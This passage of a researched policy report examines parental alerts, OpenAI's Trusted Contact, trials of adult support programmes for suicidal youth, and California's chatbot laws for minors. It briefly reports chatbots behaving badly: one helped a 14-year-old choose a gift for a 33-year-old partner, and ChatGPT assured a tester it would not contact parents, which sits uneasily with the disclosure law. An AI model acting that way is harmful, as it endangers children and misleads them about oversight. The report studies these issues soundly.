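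A parent judging by single events would want to know about Ruth at once, but could read Tom's conversation from any one evening and see only a sad boy getting a kind reply. An expert looking for patterns would start to worry about Tom after a few weeks, but might give Ruth a hotline number and wait to see whether she raised the subject again. Ruth may have been exaggerating, but she may also never give another warning.

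Specialists don't always need a pattern of messages to spot a problem either. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asks a chatbot for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and anyone could tell from that message alone that something was wrong. Practitioners were alarmed that a chatbot simply helped with the gift.

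### What parents ask to see

The 24 parents interviewed by Driscoll and colleagues had less context, because each scenario was a single message and reply. They discussed as many of the 12 scenarios as they could in 45 minutes.

The parents' most common worry was the child's intentions, which 20 of them raised. In one scenario, a child asks how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. The chatbot refuses, but one parent still wanted to address the child's "ill intentions" right away. Thirteen parents worried that the chatbot had missed what the child really meant, and five worried that a child could become too dependent on it. Many parents would therefore want to know about a message even if the chatbot had handled it well.

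| What parents asked for | Parents, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Alerts about flagged activity | 20 |
| Full transcripts to read afterwards | 13 |
| Summaries | 8 |
| Sitting with the child during use | 1 |
| Checking in during use | 1 |

Parents could ask for more than one of these. Most wanted alerts because they preferred to step in when something looked wrong rather than supervise every conversation. Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts as well. Parents also asked for alerts about subjects a child keeps returning to, so they care about patterns as well as single events.

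The study used single exchanges, so patterns across several exchanges were hard to consider. The researchers had also chosen scenarios that an earlier group of parents disagreed about. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the range of parents' worries than of how often everyday chats would worry them.

### The time it takes to read a log

Driscoll and colleagues used single exchanges partly to save time. In a pilot with four other parents, conversations of a few exchanges took three to five times as long to check. These longer conversations raised largely the same concerns, but they were still too short to show a slow decline.

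Yu and colleagues used excerpts instead of full conversations because some of the donated logs took up to 40 minutes to read. The 11 young people donated an average of 23 logs each. If a typical log took ten minutes to read (an invented figure), a parent would need almost four hours to get through one teenager's logs.

Few parents would do that regularly, so most would probably skim, and a parent who skims is more likely to notice single events than patterns. Emotional support is also hard to spot in a log, as Berkane and colleagues argue, so a parent with access to every word could still miss what is happening to Tom.

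Software is better suited to finding such patterns because it can count how often a subject comes up and compare this week with last month. One expert suggested including these figures in alerts, and another suggested adding a risk level and advice on how to raise the subject. Parents also wanted context and advice. Neither of the two published ChatGPT alerts included how often the concern had come up.

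### What each mistake costs

An unnecessary alert can lead to a confrontation that damages a teenager's trust. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* reports that about a quarter of parents who had received suicide risk alerts from a monitoring app saw a negative effect on their child's trust in them. This figure is based on the parents' own impressions, and a teenager who has stopped confiding in a parent may not say so. The risk to trust may be greater if the child didn't know how much the app would share with their parents.

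Waiting for a pattern also has drawbacks, and some patterns contain no alarming message. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. People described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also emotional dependence, replacing friends with the chatbot and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. Such problems develop over weeks, so Namvarpour and colleagues argue that safety measures have to address the relationship over time.

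The table uses invented numbers to compare two rules for sending alerts. In this example, 100 of 1,000 teenagers write at least one alarming message, and 12 of those 100 are in danger. Only 28 of the 100 write three or more such messages, including 8 of the 12 in danger. A quarter of unnecessary alerts damage trust.

| When the parent gets an alert | Teenagers in danger whose parents learn of it | Unnecessary alerts | Families with damaged trust |
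|---|---|---|---|
| After the first alarming message | 12 | 88 | 22 |
| After the third | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Waiting spares 17 families the damage but leaves four parents unaware that their child is in danger. Most parents would surely want the first rule for messages about suicide, but waiting seems much more sensible for messages about cannabis or a crush on a fictional character. A company can use both rules, one for each kind of subject. Neither rule would identify Tom, because both depend on counting alarming messages and he doesn't write any.

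### Are the experts better judges?

The interviews cannot show which group judged the conversations better, because the researchers didn't establish whether any of the young people were in danger. The experts also read only excerpts, where a pattern lasting weeks is hard to see. They explained how they would judge a longer history, but didn't have to find a worrying trend in 40 minutes of chat.

It is also uncertain whether training explains the difference between the groups. Participants counted as experts if they had a relevant degree or work experience, and they didn't need a clinical licence. Six of the 13 experts were aged 20 to 30, ten had no children, and four completed only part of the study. Perhaps people worry more about single messages once they have a teenager of their own. But two of the three experts with children warned that monitoring would damage trust. With so few people,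 this is only slight evidence that training matters too.

Specialists also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, partly because some prioritized immediate safety while others cared more about keeping the person engaged.

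They were rating the chatbot's replies, not the danger to the user. But Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. An expert who decides that Ruth's message can wait may therefore be no better than her mother at telling whether Ruth is in danger.

### What a parent knows about the child

A parent may know things that change the meaning of a message. In one scenario from Driscoll and colleagues' study, a child asks how to get only perfect scores and never make a mistake in class. The chatbot praises the child's drive, explains that mistakes are normal and gives study tips. Someone judging by events would find nothing alarming, while a person looking for patterns would ask how often the child says such things. A parent might already know that the child was sick with nerves before the last two tests, or that a grandparent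 has promised a bicycle for good marks.

The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed often wanted this kind of information. One who was asked about a child with an absent parent said the right response depended on whether she knew the child personally and whether the mother was nearby. Most thought chatbots should ask questions before giving advice. If professionals don't want to judge a message without its context, the person who knows the context has an advantage in judging it.

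But the parent can be part of the problem. One practitioner objected when a chatbot told a child without enough food to talk to a parent, because the parent might be struggling with an addiction. Parents can also know less than they think, as Jones and colleagues' study of suicidal thoughts showed.

Neither interview study tested whether knowing a child helps in judging their conversations, because parents in both studies judged strangers or invented children. In a better experiment, teenagers would donate conversations and three people would judge each one: the teenager's parent, a specialist who knows nothing about the teenager, and a specialist who has read a page of background written by the parent. A clinician would interview each teenager separately to find out how they were doing. If the specialist with the background page came closest to the clinician's assessment, companies could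 ask parents for such information instead of relying on them to interpret an alert alone.

### What teenagers would accept

Researchers do not seem to have asked teenagers directly which of their chatbot conversations a parent should be able to see. The closest evidence, from studies of how teenagers seek help, suggests that many would object to broad access.

A national US survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults, or about 8 million people, had asked a chatbot about their mental health. Around 5 million of them had told nobody, some perhaps because they thought it too trivial to mention.

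In *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, adolescents feared that their parents would judge them or dismiss their feelings, and said they would answer a doctor's questions about suicide more honestly with their parents out of the room. Some were less open because they didn't understand what the doctor was required to tell their parents. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, adolescents discussing apps and AI wanted a "confidential space" and worried about other people accessing their data.

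These findings don't rule out alerts. Doctors and counsellors promise confidentiality except in emergencies, and a chatbot that explained its own exceptions could reduce the uncertainty that kept some adolescents quiet with their doctors.

People most at risk of suicide may be the least likely to want a chatbot to alert someone. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which is not specifically about teenagers, people ranked six possible chatbot replies to a suicidal message. Three replies continued the conversation, and three offered resources or passed the person on to other help. Preferences were scored from −3 to +3, with positive scores favouring resources or other help. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of risk. The last group was divided between the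 two kinds of reply rather than opposed to outside help, and might feel differently about a message to a parent than about a helpline.

Adolescents and parents also differ on what makes a good reply. In *I am here for you* (2025), 67% of adolescents and 53% of parents preferred a chatbot with a warm, "relational" style. Among parents, 29% preferred a "transparent" one, compared with 14% of adolescents. A parent reading a log may therefore object to the warmth that made the adolescent willing to talk.

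Driscoll and colleagues suggest keeping chats private by default. A parent who wanted to see more would have to give a reason and a time limit, and the child would know about any change. This would suit families that can negotiate, but a parent who frightens a child could insist on seeing more. The research agenda *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* lists as an open question whether chatbots can recognise when involving a parent would be dangerous.

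Participants in Yu and colleagues' study proposed leaving more of the decision to the teenager. After an intense conversation, a neutral character would appear and ask how it had gone. Yu and colleagues suggest that the character could also ask whether the teenager would like to talk to someone they trust, without revealing the whole conversation to that person. Ruth could then choose an aunt or a teacher instead of her mother. If she didn't want to talk to anyone, the company would still have to decide whether to alert her parents.

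## Trusted Contact and trials of trained non-specialist helpers

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult who uses ChatGPT choose in advance who should hear about a crisis. The contact is usually a friend or relative with no training, so the feature depends on what such a person can do after a warning. Nobody seems to have tested that directly, but researchers have run trials in which they trained ordinary adults to help suicidal young people.

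### How Trusted Contact works

The user enters one adult's email address and, preferably, phone number in the settings. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user has to choose someone else. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes what happens after that:

1. Software looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
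2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
3. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It names the user, explains that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes nothing the user wrote.

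The second step, the warning, may be the most useful. Reviewers receive a conversation only after the user has seen the warning, so the user always has a chance to talk to their contact first. Someone who rings their sister after reading it gets her help even if the reviewers later decide against sending a message. But the warning could frighten a user into closing the app. Users can remove their contact at any time, and OpenAI's main help page does not explain whether doing so would stop a review already under way.

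Trusted Contact works only on personal accounts, so it doesn't cover a student who uses ChatGPT through a university workspace. It may also have become narrower. At launch, OpenAI wrote of users who discuss harming themselves, but its help pages now mention only suicide, so it is unclear whether a user who self-harms without wanting to die would still trigger a message.

The announcement and help pages include no data on how many adults have named a contact, how many messages OpenAI has sent or what the contacts did next. Uptake is probably low, as it was for Instagram's optional safety tools. A person already in crisis is unlikely to look for a setting that takes up to a week to start working, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

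### Choice and consent

ChatGPT's alerts to parents, like those to trusted contacts, leave out the conversation. The two features differ much more in how much say the user has. Alerts to parents are on by default once a parent and teenager link accounts, while an adult has to set up Trusted Contact. Linking also lets the parent change the teenager's settings, whereas a trusted contact has no control over the account. OpenAI's description of parent alerts does not mention any warning to the teenager.

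Letting adults choose their contact makes it less likely that an alert will reach an abuser, which is one of the worst failures. A teenager with an abusive father may have no other parent to link to, but an adult can name a friend instead of a relative. However, a controlling partner could insist on being the contact, and would be hard to remove discreetly because OpenAI may notify contacts when a user removes them.

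The contact must also consent, and a friend is freer to decline the invitation than a parent is to decline responsibility for a child. A contact who accepts but later wants to leave must write to OpenAI's support team, and removal may take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. OpenAI suggests that the contact tell the user, if they feel comfortable doing so.

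A friend may know less than a parent about how the user has been sleeping or eating, and may live in another city. OpenAI recommends choosing someone who is usually reachable and talking to them beforehand about what support would look like. That conversation could help even if no message follows, because the friend learns that the user sometimes struggles.

### What OpenAI asks of the contact

OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to find a private moment, start with a general question and listen before trying to solve anything. Contacts worried about suicide should ask about it plainly, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts. They should avoid guilt and judgment, offer to help the person contact a helpline or a professional, and agree on when to talk again. If they cannot reach the person, they can try another trusted person. They should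 call emergency services if the danger seems immediate.

This advice is sensible, but it is a lot to take in if a contact first reads it late at night, perhaps a year after accepting the invitation. OpenAI also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. That may stop some people from refusing the role, but it may not comfort a contact who reads the message too late.

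### Adults whom suicidal teenagers choose

The trials closest to Trusted Contact tested the Youth-Nominated Support Team programme. Cheryl King, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues asked teenagers in psychiatric hospitals to name people they wanted to support them after they went home. Staff then taught those people how to help.

King and colleagues published the first trial in 2006 as *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)*. They randomly assigned 289 suicidal teenagers to usual treatment, with or without a support team for six months. The teams made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, emotional symptoms or everyday functioning.

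Girls seemed to benefit somewhat. Parents reported that girls with a team functioned better than other girls, and the girls themselves reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts. But the finding on suicidal thoughts comes from an analysis of those who actually received the programme. Girls who stay in a programme may be more motivated, or have more helpful families, than those who drop out, so this comparison loses much of the protection of random assignment. Only 92 participants were boys, too few to show whether the programme works differently for them.

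For the second trial, published in 2009, the researchers shortened the programme to three months and stopped letting teenagers choose another young person as a supporter. According to CrimeSolutions' *Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II*, a review for the US Department of Justice, the 448 participants were 13 to 17 years old, and all had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 223 to the programme and 225 to usual treatment alone.

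Teenagers in the programme named an average of 3.4 adults each, such as relatives, teachers and coaches. About three quarters included a parent. The adults attended a session of about an hour with a mental health professional, who explained the teenager's difficulties and treatment plan, the warning signs of suicide, how to get emergency help and how to talk with the teenager. Staff phoned the adults every week to answer questions and encouraged them to contact the teenager weekly.

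The staff had more preparation than the adults. All had at least three years' experience with adolescents and families. They completed 12 hours of training for the programme, passed an exam and met a supervisor every week.

Six weeks after the start, teenagers with a support team had fewer suicidal thoughts than those without one. The American philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) reports that this benefit had disappeared by 12 months. The programme also had no clear effect on depression, substance use or suicide attempts during the year. About a fifth of the teenagers in each group missed the 12-month assessment, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, but the trial provides no sign of a lasting one.

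The teenagers with a team did get more treatment over the year, according to parents' reports. They attended an average of 26.2 therapy sessions, compared with 22.5 in the other group, and 12.1% took part in outpatient drug or alcohol treatment, compared with 6.0%. Helping teenagers keep their appointments is a modest achievement, but an adult without clinical skills can do it.

### Fewer deaths 11 to 14 years later

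In 2019 King's team checked US death records for all 448 participants. Fifteen had died, all aged 18 to 26, and only two of the fifteen had been in the programme.

| Cause of death | Usual treatment (225 people) | With a support team (223 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-related | 9 | 0 |
| Suicide | 3 | 1 |
| Road accident or homicide | 1 | 1 |
| All causes | 13 (5.8%) | 2 (0.9%) |

Taken at face value, the programme prevented about one death for every 20 teenagers. CrimeSolutions had rated it "No Effects" in 2014 based on the 12-month results, but after this result it raised the rating to "Promising" in 2020.

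The data on deaths are better than questionnaires in some ways. The staff who matched names to death records did not know which group each person was in, and the records cover people who had stopped answering the researchers' questions years before. The groups were also similar at the start, except that those in the programme reported using more alcohol and drugs, which should have led to more drug-related deaths among them rather than fewer.

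If the programme made no difference, each death would be about equally likely to occur in either group, and chance would split 15 deaths 13 to 2 or more unevenly less than 1% of the time. But if three of the 13 had survived and three more people in the programme had died, the split would have been 10 to 5, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality*, says it is very difficult to draw conclusions from so few deaths.

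The researchers also had not named deaths as a main outcome before the trial, and they measured several other outcomes. If a programme had no effect, a trial measuring 20 unrelated outcomes would have about a 14% chance of finding at least one result this extreme. Arnold Ventures therefore warns that the finding could be a false positive and recommends repeating the trial.

It is also hard to explain how the programme could have worked. Suicides account for only two of the eleven deaths separating the groups, and drug-related deaths for nine. More teenagers in the programme had received drug or alcohol treatment, which may be part of the explanation, but their substance use was not measurably lower during that first year. In the University of Michigan Depression Center's *Fewer deaths seen among young adults who got extra adult support*, King suggests that small benefits may have built on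 one another over time. That is possible, but it would mean that three months of support prevented deaths years later while barely changing anything the researchers measured in between.

The university's account also states that the study cannot show cause and effect, which is too cautious because random assignment is designed to do that. The problem is that the result comes from a single unplanned comparison of 15 deaths and could too easily be due to chance. Researchers in Detroit are planning a computer-assisted version alongside therapy, but Find Trial's *Combining the Youth-Nominated Support Team with CBT for Black adolescents* describes a pilot with only 15 teenagers, far too few to settle whether the programme saves lives.

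### Training adults to recognise risk

Far more adults have taken gatekeeper training, which teaches people such as teachers, relatives and coaches to notice signs of suicide risk, ask about it and direct the person toward help. A common version is QPR, short for "question, persuade, refer".

The best evidence on whether this prevents suicide attempts comes from SEYLE (Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe), a trial that Danuta Wasserman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2015. They randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European Union countries, with 11,110 pupils, to one of four groups. In the first, teachers and other staff took QPR training. In the second, pupils took part in role-play and discussion about mental health and coping with crises. In the third, professionals screened pupils for risk. The control schools only put up educational posters.

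After a year, 1.51% of pupils in the control schools reported a new suicide attempt, compared with 0.70% in schools with the programme for pupils. The difference is roughly one pupil in every 120. Neither training the staff nor screening the pupils reduced attempts significantly compared with the control schools.

The teachers in SEYLE had to notice which of their many pupils was in danger, a task that software performs for a trusted contact. A teacher who never spotted the right pupil could not use the rest of the training. The trial therefore does not show that an alerted adult is useless. It does suggest that teaching young people to recognise a crisis and seek help can achieve more than asking adults to watch for one. ChatGPT's message encouraging users to call their contact has a similar aim, but it is a few lines of text, whereas the pupils had several hours of classes.

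Training makes adults feel more capable. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* (von Spreckelsen, Waslam and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,182 Dutch adults who took a free one-hour course based on QPR. Family members of young people with suicidal thoughts rated their own knowledge at an average of 9.1 out of 20 before the course and 15.3 after it, well above the 12.1 that health workers gave themselves before it.

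But only 7% of the people who took the course were family members, while almost nine in ten took it in a professional role or as part of their education. Relatives, friends and others who came for personal reasons were also more likely to stop before the end (40%, compared with 15% of the rest). A chatbot company that offered trusted contacts a course could have the same problems.

Three months later, 40% of those who answered a follow-up survey had talked with a young person who had suicidal thoughts, and 27% had helped one find support. Their knowledge and confidence at the end of the course did not predict whether they did either. People who took further training were more likely to have done both. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues think this may mean an hour online isn't enough. However, the analysis counted people who had not met a suicidal young person as not having helped one. A school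 counsellor who meets many such pupils has more reason to take another course and more occasions to help, so the extra training may have made no difference.

The survey is also weak evidence because only about one participant in ten answered it and there was no control group. A study of 427 people, *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program*, found a similar pattern. Participants' knowledge and confidence rose substantially, but they reported only a small increase in what they actually did.

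The Dutch participants also said that some young people resisted, often because they didn't want their parents to know. When one participant planned to inform a student's parents, the student flatly refused. The participant then let her choose between her parents and her family doctor, and she chose the doctor. Other participants found that the person was willing to accept help but faced a long waiting list. Even when an alert is accurate and the adult responds well, the same resistance or waiting lists can keep a young person from getting help.

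### Daily texts and safer homes

When a suicidal teenager comes home from an emergency department, parents do much of the work of preventing another crisis. *Building Toward a Text-Based Intervention for Parents of Suicidal Adolescents* (Ahamed, 2025) reports a pilot trial with 120 of these parents. Some received daily texts for six weeks encouraging them to follow the recommended safety measures, while a control group did not. Such texts would cost much less than half a year of phone calls from a professional, and a company could send them to any number of people.

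Parents who received the texts did more to prevent suicide, by about half a standard deviation, both at the end of the six weeks and six weeks later. Their teenagers' risk of attempting suicide at any given time during the 12 weeks was an estimated 77% lower than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 94% lower to 4% lower, so the benefit could be very large or almost nothing. This analysis was exploratory, and estimates from trials this small often shrink in larger ones.

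Of these studies, the pilot still tested the thing most like a message on a guardian's phone. It also shows why a message may need follow-ups. These parents already knew about the danger, so the texts gave them something to do each day, and reminders to keep doing it, instead of a warning. A full-size trial with 420 participants began in December 2025 and should finish in July 2028, according to Tundra Space's *Text-based Support for Parents of Adolescents Following an Emergency Department Visits*, an entry in a directory of medical studies.

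Reviews of other programmes that start in emergency departments give less reason for optimism. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* lists four trials that measured young people's suicidal thoughts, and none showed a clear effect. One of them tested a crisis programme for families. The families functioned better afterwards (by 0.53 standard deviations), but the young people had no fewer suicidal thoughts. Better family relationships are still worth having and may help in a later crisis.

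Clinicians also routinely advise families to put dangerous items out of reach. They reason that the most intense part of a suicidal crisis is often short, so a delay can give the person time to get through it. Parents are well placed to follow this advice because they control the home and don't need counselling skills to do it. However, Children's Health's *All Clinical Trials*, which describes a planned study of texts about home safety for parents, notes that there is little experimental research on how well the advice works, especially for adolescents.

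The case for making the home safer therefore rests more on reasoning than on trials with teenagers. Making the home safer is still one of the more practical steps to suggest in an alert, since it takes little effort from a parent and can help even if the teenager refuses to talk. A trusted contact who lives elsewhere may find it harder. OpenAI suggests that contacts ask what would help the person feel safe, but its guidance includes no specific advice about the home.

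### What a single message lacks

None of these trials tested an alert from an AI system. Most of the young people in the programmes that followed a hospital visit were already known to be suicidal and had some contact with professionals, which may not be true of a ChatGPT user. The trials also involved young people, while Trusted Contact is for adults. Alerts could be less effective than the help tested in these trials, because the trials' helpers had much more support, or more effective, because an alert may reveal suicidal thoughts that the guardian didn't know about. Many parents in the study by Jones and colleagues were unaware of their child's suicidal thoughts.

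The support programme also included several things that a message from OpenAI does not:

| | Alert to a parent | Trusted Contact | Youth-Nominated Support Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the adult | Parent and teenager agree to link accounts | The user | The teenager, with help from staff |
| Number of adults | One | One | 3.4 on average |
| Preparation | Written advice | Written advice | About an hour with a professional |
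| Information about the person's treatment | None | None | Difficulties and treatment plan |
| Professional backup | Details of helplines | Details of helplines | Weekly calls for three months |

Trusted Contact resembles the programme mainly in letting people choose who helps them. Choosing probably makes a conversation easier, but the trials cannot separate its effect from that of the training or the weekly calls, because teenagers received either the whole programme or none of it. King's team found that even the whole programme had little measurable effect after a year, so one message with a link to advice is unlikely to do much more for people who are already getting help.

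The message could still matter a great deal on the night it arrives, because a friend who drives over and stays until morning may prevent a death. Trials of long-term support are a poor test of this kind of help, since a questionnaire 12 months later would not necessarily detect the difference.

OpenAI could cheaply add some of what Trusted Contact lacks. It could let users name two or three people, so that someone can still respond to an alert if one of them is asleep. It could also text contacts one practical suggestion at a time, starting the day after an alert and continuing for some weeks. If it sent these texts to a random half of the contacts who agreed to take part, it could ask both groups, and the users, what happened next.

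## Laws and settlements that give parents the overseer's role

OpenAI introduced its parental controls and Trusted Contact before any law required them. California has since decided which tools companies must offer the parents of minors, and what companies must do for children whose parents never use them.

### California's first law and a vetoed ban

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The term can therefore include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

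The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) puts every duty on the company and none on parents. The company must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

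From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The reports won't show how many parents received an alert, because the law doesn't require alerts.

A second bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by barring companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *AB 1064* (2025), Newsom vetoed it because he feared that such broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products, and he promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

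Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in backing a ballot measure that merged their competing proposals. The measure, announced in January, would have required companies to let parents monitor and limit their children's AI use and to alert parents to signs of self-harm (Common Sense Media, 2026). It would also have required independent audits and banned advertising aimed at children.

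Child safety advocates and other groups objected to the measure and to how it came about. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the charity Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the measure. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and lawmakers used its framework as the starting point for SB 1119.

### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 July 2027.

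The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires four default settings for users under 18:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in new ones. Companies may relax this for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective safeguards.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total use of the company's chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

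Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16, but the law doesn't require companies to offer this for older teenagers.

This largely solves the problem of low uptake for time limits. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 teenagers have linked accounts, and 40 of their parents set a daily limit. If limits are optional, only those 40 have one. Under Adam's Law, the 900 without a linked parent have a limit automatically. Even if 60 of the 100 linked parents remove the limit, 940 teenagers still have one.

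The limits may also persuade more families to link accounts. At present, a teenager gains little by inviting a parent. From July 2027, a 16-year-old who wants a third hour of help before an exam will have to ask a parent. Each new link also makes alerts possible. But some teenagers will claim to be adults instead, and those who can't safely involve a parent will be limited to two hours.

The law still relies on parents to help establish a child's age. Companies must use an age signal from the device or app store, or apply the children's protections to everyone. According to the committee's analysis, parents will be able to enter the child's age range when they set up the device. A child who uses a parent's old tablet might therefore count as an adult, unless the company has other evidence of the child's age.

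Adam's Law may also leave a six-month gap between the old rules for minors and the new ones. It deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors but sets no later date for doing so. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the old break reminders would stop being compulsory in January 2027, while the new rules begin in July.

### Alerts are optional for the company

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The statute is weaker than that. If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

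1. Notify the parent as soon as practicable, if the child has a linked account and the message would not risk serious harm to the child. The company must tell the child that it is doing so.
2. Give the child a direct way to contact the 988 crisis line or a similar service.

A company can therefore comply by offering the crisis line without ever alerting a parent. For a child without a linked account, only the crisis line can work.

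The stricter version the committee considered in July required a notification within 12 hours if a linked child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered, not only suicide and self-harm. It also required companies to tell parents when a child changed or disabled a parental control. The final law drops both requirements.

The narrower trigger should produce fewer unnecessary alerts, and a 12-hour deadline would have been too long for an emergency. But "as soon as practicable" is harder to enforce. If an alert takes three days, as one did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, lawyers could argue about whether a faster one was practicable.

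The law is stricter about honesty towards the child, requiring companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. ChatGPT told a tester that it would not contact the parents, and that assurance would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

A company that learns a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable, and must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Neither this law nor SB 243 requires companies to publish how many families have linked accounts, how many alerts they send or how long the alerts take. Independent auditors will have to examine how companies tested their safeguards, but not before 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032.

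### Other states, Congress and Australia

New York lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 that builds on AB 1064, and two groups urged California to adopt parts of it. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on AI companions in September, though a senior Republican objected that it was too invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026).

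Members of Congress disagree about how much to leave to parents. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Two later Senate bills would give parents a larger role. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which is meant to make chatbot companies prioritise children's safety and privacy, and "parental empowerment". A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents to use and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

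In June 2026 the House passed its own package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package left out a "duty of care", a general legal obligation to protect young users that many senators consider essential. A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

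Australia relies much less on parents. Since December 2025, social media platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts, and a parent cannot consent to an exception. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require chatbot companies to check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations or material that encourages self-harm. The law penalises neither parents nor children. The protection works without a linked account, but it depends on the age checks, which some children will get around.

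### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta reached a proposed settlement with 52 attorneys general, who had accused it of misleading the public about how Instagram and Facebook might harm young people. *An Update on the Harms of Social Media on Teen Mental Health* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta and the states announced it.

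Its main time limit resembles the one in Adam's Law. Teenagers would have two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and would need a parent's permission to turn the limit off. By default, they also could not use the main features of either app between midnight and 6 a.m.

Meta would give parents who set up supervision more information than before, notifying them when a teenager links a second account and sending periodic updates on attempts to change protective settings. The notices about second accounts could help with a common weakness of supervision tools, which is that a teenager can move to an account the parent doesn't know about. None of the terms Kuntz lists is specific to Meta's chatbots.

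The table compares what each measure leaves to parents.

| Measure | What the company must do | What a parent can do | If no parent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Have a suicide protocol, remind minors to take breaks | Nothing beforehand | The same protection applies |
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Keep chatbots capable of listed harms away from minors | Nothing beforehand | The same protection would have applied |
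| Ballot measure (halted) | Offer controls and self-harm alerts, use protective settings | Monitor and limit use, receive alerts | Protective settings would have remained |
| Adam's Law (from July 2027) | Apply strict defaults, offer a parent alert or crisis line in an emergency | Link an account, change the defaults | The defaults stay and the child gets the crisis line |
| GUARD Act (proposed) | Keep AI companions away from minors | Nothing | The ban would still apply |
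| Australia's chatbot codes | Check ages before allowing certain content | Nothing | The same protection applies |
| Meta settlement (proposed) | Limit daily use, block access at night | Approve changes, set up supervision | The limits stay but nobody receives notices |

### Who should be responsible?

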